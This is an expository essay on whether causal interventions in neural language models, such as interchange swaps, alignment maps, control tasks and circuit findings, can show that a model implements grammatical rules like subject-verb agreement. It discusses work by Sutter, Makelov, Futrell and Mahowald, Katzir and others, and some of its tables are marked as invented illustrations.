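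Suppose a computation reads "key", stores "singular" and outputs "is". A stone that warms in the sun from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees carries out this computation if 10 degrees stands for reading "key", 11 for storing "singular" and 12 for outputting "is". Under other labels, the stone also carries out any other three-step computation. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because it would make any claim that a system computes something trivially true.

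The philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential reply. If the computation had read "keys", it would have stored "plural" and output "are", and nothing about the stone corresponds to this. The labels also treat each state of the stone as an indivisible whole, whereas the computation has separate parts that affect one another. Chalmers required a system to have a part for each part of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, has a similar requirement. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, people have presumed that such requirements avoid the triviality arguments.

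### A theorem about unrestricted maps

They don't, if the map can be anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that the alignment map may be any reversible function of each layer's states. The proof needs five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with sentences.
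- Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm to fit, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild, and none of them concerns how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues show, for example, that a Transformer with random weights satisfies the assumption about different inputs with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision.

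Even under the theorem, a network that always follows the subject rule can't implement the nearest-noun rule, because the two rules sometimes give different verbs. Interchange was meant to distinguish between algorithms that always choose the same verb, but it can't when the map is unrestricted. An example is one algorithm that stores the subject's number and another that stores which noun is the subject and looks up its number later.

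The proof builds a lookup table into the map. The map gives each network state new coordinates, and Sutter and colleagues choose them so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. A swap then combines a coordinate from one sentence with coordinates from another. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can assign it to any unused network state, and it assigns it to one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Such a state is always available because infinitely many states lead to each output.

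In the earlier swap from "Beside the keys, the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinets", the number-storing algorithm requires "is" and the noun-storing algorithm requires "are". We can show that the same network implements either algorithm, because the verb depends on which map we choose. One map turns the mixed coordinates into a state that gives "is", and another turns them into a state that gives "are".

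### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone would find one in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They tested models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested for has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then picks the other person.

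The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The ability to pick the right name must have come from the maps, which were trained on a million interventions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start of training onward. In one of five repeats with separately trained copies of this model, the search failed to find a good map, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that more careful tuning would have found one.

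They also repeated the experiment in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, scores for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer and exceeded 80% even on an untrained network.

The maps did have limits. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 50%, or chance, with every kind of map they tried. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map for this algorithm on only 1,000 examples, the map scored over 99% on those examples. When they trained it on 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. This suggests that the map was memorising its training examples, and could memorise a thousand but not a million.

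Geiger, Harding and Icard keep causal abstraction as the account of what it takes to implement an algorithm and accept the consequence, though one could instead conclude that the account is wrong. They describe a system for the task with two pairs in which one part records whether the first pair match, and another works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair match, but this follows from the other two results, because the second pair match exactly when both results are "yes" or both are "no". A suitable map can therefore redescribe the system as one that compares each pair separately. Setting the missing variable then means changing how a part of the system works, not just its value.

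Many people would deny that this system really compares both pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that it does so in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the system exactly as the algorithm specifies. They think people are reluctant to agree because of their sense of what makes a good explanation, whereas a true claim of implementation may explain very little. This position is consistent, but it means that a linguist would naturally read much more into "the model implements the agreement rule" than the claim contains. The extra content has to come from restrictions on the map or from further tests.

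### Several explanations for one network

A network can also have many explanations when each variable of the algorithm has to correspond to particular neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two ways to compute this are "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to check every explanation of the kinds that interpretability researchers look for.

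They tested only two candidate algorithms, and the network implemented both perfectly, each in several places. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network and then interpreting them. Many circuits computed the function without error on their own, and each had several consistent interpretations as logical operations. The finding that a simple trained network fits many algorithms is similar to Balcarras's philosophical argument that one mechanism fits many grammars.

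How much this matters depends on what explanations are for. Explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes, as Williams and colleagues emphasise, or when they leave out different details. But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the omitted details the same, and the explanations still conflicted. A linguist who asks whether a model marks singular number or only plural also has one purpose, and can't accept both answers about the same model.

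Their network had only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm had very few chances to fail. A language model handles far more inputs, so fewer algorithms should fit all of them by chance. But it also has far more neurons and directions, so there are more places to find an accidental fit.

### Directions that the network does not use

A search can also find a direction that controls the output but plays no part in the network's normal operation. Swapping one direction of a state, unlike swapping the whole state, may produce a state that the network never reaches by itself.

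Suppose a component of a network produces two numbers. Later layers ignore the first number, which is −1 after singular subjects and 1 after plural ones. A positive second number would push the verb toward "are", but this number is always 0. The component therefore contributes nothing to agreement, and some other part of the network does the work. Swapping either number alone changes nothing. But consider what happens if we take a sentence with a singular subject and swap in the plural value along the diagonal between the two, *a* = (1, 1)/√2:

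new state = (−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) *a* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the verb may change to "are". The diagonal direction looks like the network's representation of grammatical number, since it differs between singular and plural subjects and changing it changes the verb. But it differs only because of the first number, which later layers don't use, and it changes the verb only through the second, which is the same for singular and plural subjects.

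Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report finding it in real models. On sentences about giving, like the one with Juana and Kristi, distributed alignment search found a single direction in a layer of neurons that seemed to encode the position of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also showed that the edits researchers use to rewrite a single fact in a model's weights are roughly equivalent to swaps along one direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway where the model doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in such places.

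Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply was that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation. The point about causation seems right. Intervening on the diagonal direction changes the verb, so by Woodward's standard the direction does affect the verb. Such a component could also be described as containing two directions that both carry the subject's number and whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility but find it implausible, because their results suggest that almost every layer of neurons between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

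A claim about competence is about how the network normally gets from "key" to "is", so an effect that appears only during an experiment doesn't support it. Researchers can check for such an effect by splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and swapping each part alone. If neither swap changes the verb, the original result was probably an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does represent the position of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. It lay in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and they think such illusions are less likely there. Hao and Linzen's experiments on BERT also changed the state between layers, so by that reasoning their results are less likely to be illusions.

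### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. A rotation cannot encode a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues tested this restriction on networks for which they already knew the right answer.

In the task, a network was given three pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if the first and second pairs both matched, or if the second and third pairs both matched. One algorithm works out these two conditions and then checks whether either holds. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does. The two always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first algorithm and another to follow the second, each in its second layer. With linear maps in that layer, the right algorithm, meaning the one the network was trained to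 follow, scored perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm did about as well as the right one.

This is good evidence for linear maps when the network represents its variables linearly, but we often don't know whether it does. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks that stored a sequence in layers, with a vector's direction giving the symbol and its size giving the position. Jennifer White and colleagues (2021) found that non-linear probes recovered syntactic structure from language models better than linear ones. But probes can't show that the models use this structure. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. For grammatical number, single directions have worked well in several models. It is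 less clear whether a model also marks the subject linearly.

Assuming linearity also prevents us from testing it. In Pythia, the scores of linear maps rose with the model's ability, which makes them look more trustworthy than the non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them toward the linear view, but that they can't support the intuition with an argument. Some linear maps scored higher than the model did on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task too. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues found involves a single linear direction, so linearity alone doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

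### New inputs and new interventions

A map that works by lookup should fail on cases it hasn't seen. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but used names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100% and a linear one did fairly well. So even with a very flexible map, testing on new names distinguished the model that could do the task from the one that couldn't.

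The value of a test depends on how the new cases differ from those used to find the map. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the test inputs were new random objects of the same kind, and the non-linear maps still fitted both algorithms. For agreement, new sentences made from the same nouns are not enough. A researcher could find the map using "The key to the cabinets" and similar phrases, then test it with other nouns, with an adverb before the verb, and with relative clauses.

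Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an algorithm explains a system by supporting predictions about such cases and about what the system will do after further training. They expect the algorithm to help only if the system itself handles new inputs according to it. For instance, a new noun should set the variable for grammatical number correctly without any change to the map between network and algorithm. One could test this by teaching a model an invented noun and its plural, then using the old map to swap their grammatical number.

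Researchers can also test a map on interventions they did not use to find it. Suppose they find one map for the subject's number and another for the verb's tense by swapping one variable at a time. If the model represents the two separately, swapping both at once should turn "is" into "were". Maps that only fit the effects of single swaps need not produce this result.

Success on all these tests still leaves some doubt, because two algorithms can agree on every new case the researcher thinks of. But each additional kind of case makes a lucky match less likely. The tests are also useful to linguists, who want a rule to hold for nouns and sentences that nobody has examined.

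### Controls with random labels

Another way to test whether a high score comes from the map rather than the network is to use a task with arbitrary answers. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced such control tasks for probes in 2019, and CausalGym adapted them to interventions. For agreement, a researcher could toss a coin to assign "is" or "are" to each form of each noun, so that "key" and "keys" might both get "are" while "dogs" gets "is". The researcher then searches in the same way for a map under which swapping in a subject makes the network produce the verb assigned to that subject. No grammar has this rule, so a high score shows only that the map can memorise nouns.

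Here are invented results for a flexible non-linear map and a single linear direction. Each score comes from 400 test swaps, half of which should change the verb, so swaps that have no effect would score 50%.

| Map | Subject rule | Random labels | Difference | Subject rule, new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 92% | 88% | 4 points | 58% |
| Single direction | 85% | 54% | 31 points | 83% |

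The flexible map's 92% is weak evidence that the network follows the subject rule, because the map did almost as well on a meaningless rule. It got 368 swaps right for the real rule and 352 for the meaningless one, a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error is about 2 points, so chance alone could produce a difference this large. The single direction scored lower but provides much better evidence, because it does much worse with random labels.

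The column for new nouns needs no separate control. A coin flip set each noun's label, so a map trained on these labels has no way to predict the label of a new noun, and its score should fall to about 50%. The flexible map's drop to 58% confirms that it had mostly memorised the nouns.

A poor result on this test doesn't show that the network lacks the rule. The flexible map might score 92% and 88% on a network that follows the subject rule perfectly, which would show only that this map can't be used to detect the rule. Random labels also don't help to choose between two sensible algorithms, since a map can fail on random labels and still fit both. Researchers haven't agreed on how large the difference must be, either. Probing researchers argued for years about how to trade accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it.

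### Hypotheses from linguistics

Linguistic theory could limit which maps researchers consider. Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to understand how language works in a model will in practice have to use concepts from linguistics "or else reinvent them". Salhan and Voudouris apply this idea to the choice of maps in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose allowing only maps onto parts of the state that are consistent with known linguistic rules. They would treat each rule as a hypothesis about causes inside the model, test it for necessity and sufficiency, and measure how localised each representation is.

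Their example comes from the sounds of Turkish. In *sen* + *ge*, the *n* becomes *ŋ*, the sound at the end of English "sing", because a *g* follows. In *sen* + *de*, it stays *n*. If a model has a feature for this rule, switching the feature off should give *senge* instead of *seŋge*, and switching it on should give *seŋde* instead of *sende*. A linguist can predict both incorrect forms before anyone looks inside the model. A researcher who finds a direction that changes the output and only then decides what it means has made no such prediction.

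So far this proposal has no experimental results. It also leaves a gap, because a linguistic rule specifies which variables to look for and how the output should change, but not what shape the representation takes in a vector space. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a flexible enough map could make a model produce *senge* and *seŋde* on cue whether or not the model normally uses the rule. Researchers therefore have to combine linguistic hypotheses with simple maps and new test cases.

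Linguistic theories are most useful for deciding which algorithms to compare. A result interests linguists only if the alternatives are serious, which excludes testing a sensible rule of agreement against an absurd one. The two analyses of number are a good example of serious alternatives, because linguists had reasons for each before anyone examined a language model. One analysis treats singular as a value of its own, and the other treats it as the absence of plural.

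### What each kind of evidence supports

The evidence can bear on three kinds of claim. A claim about implementation concerns which parts of the network perform the computation. A claim about the algorithm concerns which variables the network computes and in what order. A claim about grammatical theory concerns whether one grammar describes the network's knowledge better than another. The last assumes that grammars describe knowledge.

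| Evidence | Example from agreement | Implementation | Algorithm | Grammatical theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A probe reads the subject's number from a state | Weak, since the network may not use the information | None | None |
| Necessity | Erasing number makes the model choose the wrong verb more often | Good, if its other abilities survive | Weak | Usually none, but can bear on which values a grammar should mark |
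| Interchange | After each swap, the verb is the one the rule requires | Good, if the direction is active in normal use | Good, if the map is simple and fails on random labels | Weak, since many grammars share the rule |
| Generalisation | The same map works for new nouns, new structures and combined swaps | Good | Strong | Some, since a grammar should cover new sentences |
| Comparison with rival algorithms | Swaps fit storing the number better than looking it up later | Adds little | Strongest, if every rival gets the same kind of map | Strong only if the rivals come from different grammars |

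## When no part of the network matches a grammatical category

Grammatical number is easy to test by swapping, because it has two values and a single direction controls it in several models. Networks may instead represent being a subject as a matter of degree. Under the agreement rule, a noun either is the verb's subject or is not, and linguists can show which in a tree for every sentence. But researchers who looked for subjects inside a network found something closer to a scale.

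### Degrees of subjecthood

In "The lawyer chased the dog", the verb has a subject and an object, while in "The lawyer arrived" it has only a subject. English treats both subjects alike, using "she" in "she chased the dog" and "she arrived", and "her" for objects. Basque instead puts the subject of a verb like "arrive" in the same grammatical case as an object. Linguists call such languages ergative.

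In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) used this difference to study Multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages. For each of 24 languages, they trained small classifiers on the hidden states of 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects, taking the subjects only from sentences that also had an object. They then applied the classifiers to the subjects of verbs with no object.

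The classifiers were more than 90% accurate for most languages in layers 7 to 10 on new subjects and objects of the kind they were trained on. They mostly labelled the subjects of verbs like "arrive" as subjects too, but less often than the subjects of verbs like "chase". The gap was largest for Basque, and for Hindi and Urdu, which are ergative in only part of their grammar. Even the Basque classifiers did not simply group these subjects with objects. Classifiers trained on one language also worked on others, with an average accuracy of 82.6% in layer 10, so the network seems to represent subjects and objects similarly across languages.

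The classifiers' decisions correlated strongly with passive voice, grammatical case and whether the noun referred to something alive. Papadimitriou and colleagues concluded that subjecthood in this network is a matter of degree and depends partly on meaning. Some linguists had long said this about human languages. Bernard Comrie, for example, held that a typical subject is both the topic of the sentence and the agent, the one who acts. "He" is both in "He kicked the ball". In "The lake, which Jack Frost visited, froze", the lake is the subject of "froze" but hardly an agent.

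However, a classifier can produce graded scores even if the network distinguishes subjects from objects sharply. Subjects of verbs like "chase" are usually agents and their objects usually aren't, so a classifier can tell them apart by detecting agents. It would then be less confident that "lake" is a subject in "The lake freezes". But English agreement doesn't depend on whether the subject is an agent, and "The lakes freeze" needs a plural verb just as strictly as "The lawyers chase the dog". The network might represent agency as a matter of degree and also sharply mark the noun that the verb agrees with, in which case the classifier would blend the two. Researchers would have to intervene on the network to separate them.

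In their 2026 response, Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2021 study, cite Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that models share grammatical concepts across very different languages. But Hao and Linzen's interventions on BERT suggest that it takes grammatical number from whichever words supply it, so its choice of verb may not depend on subjecthood at all, whether graded or sharp.

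### Why training leaves several mechanisms in place

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel. Some reproduce memorised text, some apply rough rules based on shallow correlations, and some are compact circuits that compute answers by a general method. The general mechanisms don't necessarily replace the cruder ones. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanisms handle a given task rather than how sophisticated the model is as a whole.

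One would expect this mixture from the way models learn. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for bad predictions, regardless of how the model arrives at them, so it favors any distinction that improves predictions. Several distinctions help with agreement, because the subject is often the first noun, the noun right before the verb, the agent or the topic. Once such cues give the right verb in most sentences, only the remaining sentences train the network to do better, and little in training removes a cue that is usually right. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied fits this description, since it kept its units for the last noun alongside those that stored the subject's number.

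Training can also remove redundant solutions from a network. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small Transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. A general method had formed alongside the memorised answers, which then faded because the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages keeping two solutions where one would do. The models began to generalise in this way only when training included weight decay or a similar constraint.

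Clock arithmetic has one exact rule for every case, so the memorised answers became useless. There is less reason to expect training to remove cues that no longer help with verb agreement, because agreement is a small part of predicting English text and those cues may still help to predict other words. For instance, knowing who acts helps to predict what happens next in a story.

A network can also have a clear representation that it doesn't always use. The model Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the contents of every square from its internal states almost perfectly, and when they flipped a disc in this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. But it seemed to rely on the record less toward the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules of thumb take less computation once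 few moves remain. A language model might likewise identify the subject in "The key to the cabinets is" but use a cruder rule in "The key is". In that case, no single mechanism would correspond to "subject" in every sentence the model processes.

### A neuron for c-command

Futrell and Mahowald imagine the opposite, a network in which one neuron matches a grammatical concept perfectly. Their example is c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree. A phrase c-commands the phrase it combines with and everything inside that phrase. The relation helps explain where words like "herself" can occur. In "Mary admires herself", "Mary" combines with "admires herself" and so c-commands "herself". In "Mary's brother admires herself", the whole phrase "Mary's brother" combines with "admires herself". "Mary" is only part of that phrase, so it does not c-command "herself", which is why the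 sentence is ungrammatical.

Suppose that researchers derive a representation for every pair of words in a sentence, and find a neuron that is positive when the first word c-commands the second and negative when it doesn't. Futrell and Mahowald think they could then draw several conclusions:

- The relation is useful for processing English, since the model developed it without being told to.
- A learner can acquire it with little built-in knowledge of language.
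- The same method can test theories about which structural relations should be most prominent in models.
- The neuron offers a way to work out how any system of connected neurons, including a brain, could represent such an abstract relation. They consider this the most important conclusion.

The conclusion about usefulness needs more support. As described, the neuron only correlates with c-command, as the output of a successfully trained probe would. To show that the model uses the neuron, a researcher would have to make the neuron's activation positive for "Mary" in "Mary's brother admires" and find that "herself" became more likely than "himself".

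Finding no neuron that matches c-command would be harder to interpret than finding one. The researchers might have used the wrong method, people might need c-command while models do without it, or neither might need it.

Futrell and Mahowald stress that "no experiment would ever give such clean results". This is plausible for c-command, but some results have come fairly close, such as those for the squares in Othello-GPT and the single direction for grammatical number in Pythia-1b. How messy a representation is seems to depend on the category, so researchers have to check each category separately.

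### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald argue that messy mechanisms behind agreement would not mean that linguists were wrong about subjects, or that a full description of the circuits should replace the rule. They base this argument on Dennett's idea of a real pattern.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if using it to describe a system takes much less space than describing every detail, and the description still supports predictions, including about what would happen in other circumstances. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate the idea with the fraction 3227/555, which equals 5.8144144144..., with 144 repeating forever. Someone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without calculating the digits before it.

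We can apply the same test to agreement, with invented numbers. A model completes 1,000 openings like "The key to the cabinets", 250 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. It always chooses the grammatical verb except in 50 of the 250 openings with a singular subject and a plural second noun. Recording each choice of "is" or "are" separately takes 1,000 bits. With a rule, we need to record only where the rule fails. If it fails in a share *e* of *n* openings, this takes about

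*n* × ( −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) ) bits.

| Description | Failures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 1,000 |
| The verb agrees with the nearest noun | 450 | 993 |
| The verb agrees with the subject | 50 | 286 |
| The same, with failures only after a singular subject and a plural second noun | 50 | 180 |

These figures exclude the length of the rule itself, which matters less as the number of openings grows. The nearest-noun rule saves almost nothing, while the subject rule saves most of the space despite its 50 failures. Specifying where those failures occur saves more. A pattern can therefore be real in Dennett's sense without being exact.

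Dennett also imagined aliens who predict human behaviour from physics alone. They can calculate that a certain clump of atoms will move toward a coffee shop, but have no idea that a person wants coffee. Their predictions are perfect but suffer from "cumbersomeness, lack of generality, and unwanted detail". Futrell and Mahowald think that explaining agreement by circuits alone, without the concept of a subject, would have the same faults.

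The circuits that researchers have found give us a good reason to keep the word "subject". A list of the components that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-1b would have changed during training, and it would share no components with the list for the LSTM. Someone who had given up the word "subject" couldn't say that both sets of components make verbs agree with their subjects, and would struggle to explain why these components belong together. But this doesn't yet show that anything inside the network corresponds to the word.

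### Where the pattern is

The invented example also illustrates Millière's complaint that too many regularities qualify as real patterns. "The verb agrees with the first noun" would also need 286 bits, because the subject is the first noun in all 1,000 openings. The two rules would make different predictions for openings such as "In this ancient kingdom, the keys", so the choice of sentences to compress matters a lot.

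In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) ask whether the patterns are in linguistic output or in cognition. The table compresses output, so it would look the same for any network that chose the same verbs, even one whose mechanism contained nothing like a subject. Linguists who follow Chomsky want to know about patterns in the mind, and they can't learn what is there from a short description of the output.

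Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that the argument reverses the levels. One of Dennett's examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. For instance, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours. Complicated shapes emerge from these rules, including "gliders" that travel across the grid. The Game of Life therefore has neat, discrete rules at the bottom and complexity at the top, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put messy circuits at the bottom and neat grammar at the top. If language resembled the Game of Life, formal grammar would be the underlying system and the untidy facts of usage would emerge from it, a picture many generative linguists would be happy with.

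In their response, Futrell and Mahowald say that belief is a better analogy. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to them still helps predict what they would say if asked. Futrell and Mahowald think the formal objects of linguistics plausibly work the same way. They add that brains are also distributed systems that compute many things approximately, so anyone who thinks competence requires an exact circuit won't find competence in a brain either. They are less confident than Millière that research will reveal which algorithms are the real ones, and say we may have to get used to "shades of gray".

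This answers the worry about levels, since Dennett's test doesn't require the lower level to be the simpler one. But it makes it more pressing to ask where the patterns are. If a belief can be real when nothing in the head matches it, a language model could follow the subject rule when nothing inside it matches "subject", and interventions couldn't find what isn't there. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the similar case of a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. Jet streams still appear in its behaviour, and a suitable classifier could detect them there, but we wouldn't say that the model understands them.

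In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt base their account of what the models capture on modal structure, meaning what is possible in a subject, what isn't, and what would happen under other conditions. They argue that a scientific model can represent this structure without representing causes or mechanisms, and that persistent success in predicting new cases is evidence that a model represents it. Kepler's model of the solar system described the planets' motions without any forces, but it captured the fact that Venus must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does. Even Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, whose circles upon circles matched no real motions, captured some modal structure, because its predictions were good.

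Ladyman and Nefdt place language models between Ptolemy and Kepler. The models predict text outside their training data and are sensitive to the hierarchical structure of sentences, but they probably use different mechanisms from ours. This is a reasonable estimate, and it limits what a circuit can explain. An astronomer could change one of Ptolemy's circles and see how the predicted position of Mars moved. That would be a causal finding about the model, but it would not explain what moves Mars. Philosophers of science call the parts of a model that represent nothing "surplus structure". A circuit for agreement might be surplus structure, even in a model that predicts English very well.

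### Rules as approximations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a stricter account of how rules relate to networks in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that the exact description of such a system is of its units and connections, and that symbolic rules approximate it, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. One of his examples was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it behaves as though it contained the laws of electricity, although it has only a large number of weak preferences about which answers go together. When time is short or the question makes no sense, its answers depart from the laws.

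Newton's mechanics is more than a useful summary, because quantum mechanics explains why it works for large objects and where it breaks down. By the same standard, if we call the subject rule an approximation, we have to explain when it will fail. Dennett's test does not require such an explanation. Lakretz and colleagues made a start on one by suggesting that units tracking the last noun interfere with the units that store the subject's number. If this is right, errors should appear when the last noun differs in number from the subject, and weakening the interfering units should make those errors rarer.

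Graded behaviour also doesn't rule out a formal theory. *Not-so-strange love* (McCoy, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built such a theory into a network. The theory was an account of syllables in Optimality Theory, which explains sound patterns by ranked constraints, such as a preference for syllables that begin with a consonant. When two constraints conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. Different rankings produce different languages, and some imaginable languages fit no ranking, so they are impossible under the theory. The researchers trained the network on many of the possible languages until it became good at learning new ones.

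The resulting network could learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, where standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it was trained on. With far more data, it could learn the impossible languages as well, so the theory's absolute distinction between possible and impossible languages became a difference in how hard they were to learn.

McCoy suggests that this network could be described as a mixture of formal and graded theories, or as discrete at Marr's computational level and graded at the algorithmic level. On either description, the formal theory helps to explain what the network does. We need it to explain why 100 examples are enough, because it determined which languages the network practised on. But these results show only what the network learns and how fast. To find out whether it has a separate state for each constraint, researchers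 would have to intervene on its states.

Futrell and Mahowald agree that ordinary language models might have learned formal machinery of this kind. If a learner with few built-in biases turned out to have learned it, they would call that "a striking victory for generativism". They don't think the success of language models is already such a victory, because the models come from a tradition that studied the distribution of words. McCoy's network can't settle the matter, because its training was designed to give it the theory's biases.

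### How a category could fail to fit

Futrell and Mahowald say that linguistic structure can be real even if the mechanisms behind it are irreducibly complex. On this view, nothing researchers find inside a network can refute or confirm grammar as a description of English. But Futrell and Mahowald also say that language models represent the kinds of structures that linguists posit, and this claim could be false for a particular category and model.

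A failed search for a grammatical category such as "subject" is much more informative if a search for another category succeeds in its place. The first researchers to study Othello-GPT looked for black and white discs, and linear probes did poorly. Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move, and linear probes succeeded almost perfectly. The network had represented the board all along in different terms, which the first failure alone could not have shown.

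Instead of the grammatical category "subject", the network might use the graded notion that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, which depends partly on who acts. A researcher could test this by comparing openings such as "The lawyers near the judge" and "The lakes near the city", along with subjects of passive sentences. If the choice of verb depended on this scale, the model should make more errors with subjects lower on it, and moving a noun's state along the scale should change the probabilities of the verbs. "Subject" would then only approximate what the network uses. If the verb stayed the same wherever the noun was on the scale, agreement would not depend on the scale, and the network might still have a sharp category of subject.

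A network might also use several unrelated states for what grammar treats as one category. In "The girl near the boys hurts herself", the subject determines the form of both the verb and the pronoun. Suppose a researcher changes the network's states so that it treats "boys" as the subject when choosing the verb, and "hurts" becomes "hurt". If the network has one state for the subject, "herself" should also become "themselves". If the verb and the pronoun depend on separate states, and researchers can change either without affecting the other, a description with two states will predict the results of these interventions better than one with a single subject. "Subject" would still be the right category for describing English, but not for describing how that network works.

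## Telling grammatical knowledge from its use inside a network

When a student says "The key to the cabinets are", psychologists call it a slip, because they think the student knows a rule that requires "is". The linguist Roni Katzir argues that we can't say the same of a language model, because a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, errors included. If he is right, a circuit that produces "are" belongs to the model's competence as much as one that produces "is", and no causal finding could separate the model's knowledge from whatever interfered with it.

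### Katzir's two distinctions

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) replies to Steven Piantadosi's proposal that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human linguistic cognition. The reply relies partly on two distinctions that apply to people but, in Katzir's view, not to models.

One distinction is between competence and performance. In "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Most people get lost in this sentence, but they do better with more time, and how much they struggle depends on things like noise and sleep. Katzir takes this as evidence that they know how such sentences work but run short of working memory. When GPT-3.5 failed to interpret a similar sentence, Katzir told it to think longer, and it failed again. Katzir concluded that when a model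 misreads a sentence, "its knowledge is flawed".

The argument also applies to subject-verb agreement. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that Transformers reliably predict the agreement errors people make when a misleading noun comes before the verb. Katzir had already argued that such similarities are superficial, because people often correct the verb when they reread their sentence, while a model does not.

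The other distinction is between what is correct and what is likely. Katzir asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical here. Katzir called the distinction "entirely foreign" to language models. *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (Katzir, 2026), a lecture from January, repeats both points and gives an example of each combination. "Kim danced" is correct and probable, "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is correct but improbable, "The key to the cabinets were missing" is incorrect but probable, and "The a dog saw" is incorrect and improbable. Katzir says people can sort these sentences by correctness or by probability, whereas models "only output probabilities".

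Danny Fox and Katzir went further in 2024, writing that the view of language models as theories of language can't derive these distinctions and so "cannot be considered a scientific theory at all". Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, objects that proponents of some established linguistic theories, such as usage-based construction grammar, also reject the distinction between competence and performance. Müller thinks they are wrong to reject it, but still counts their theories as theories. Müller agrees that language models are not theories of language, but for a different reason. Even a perfect replica of a human brain would not be a theory of language, Müller argues, because we would still have the same things to explain.

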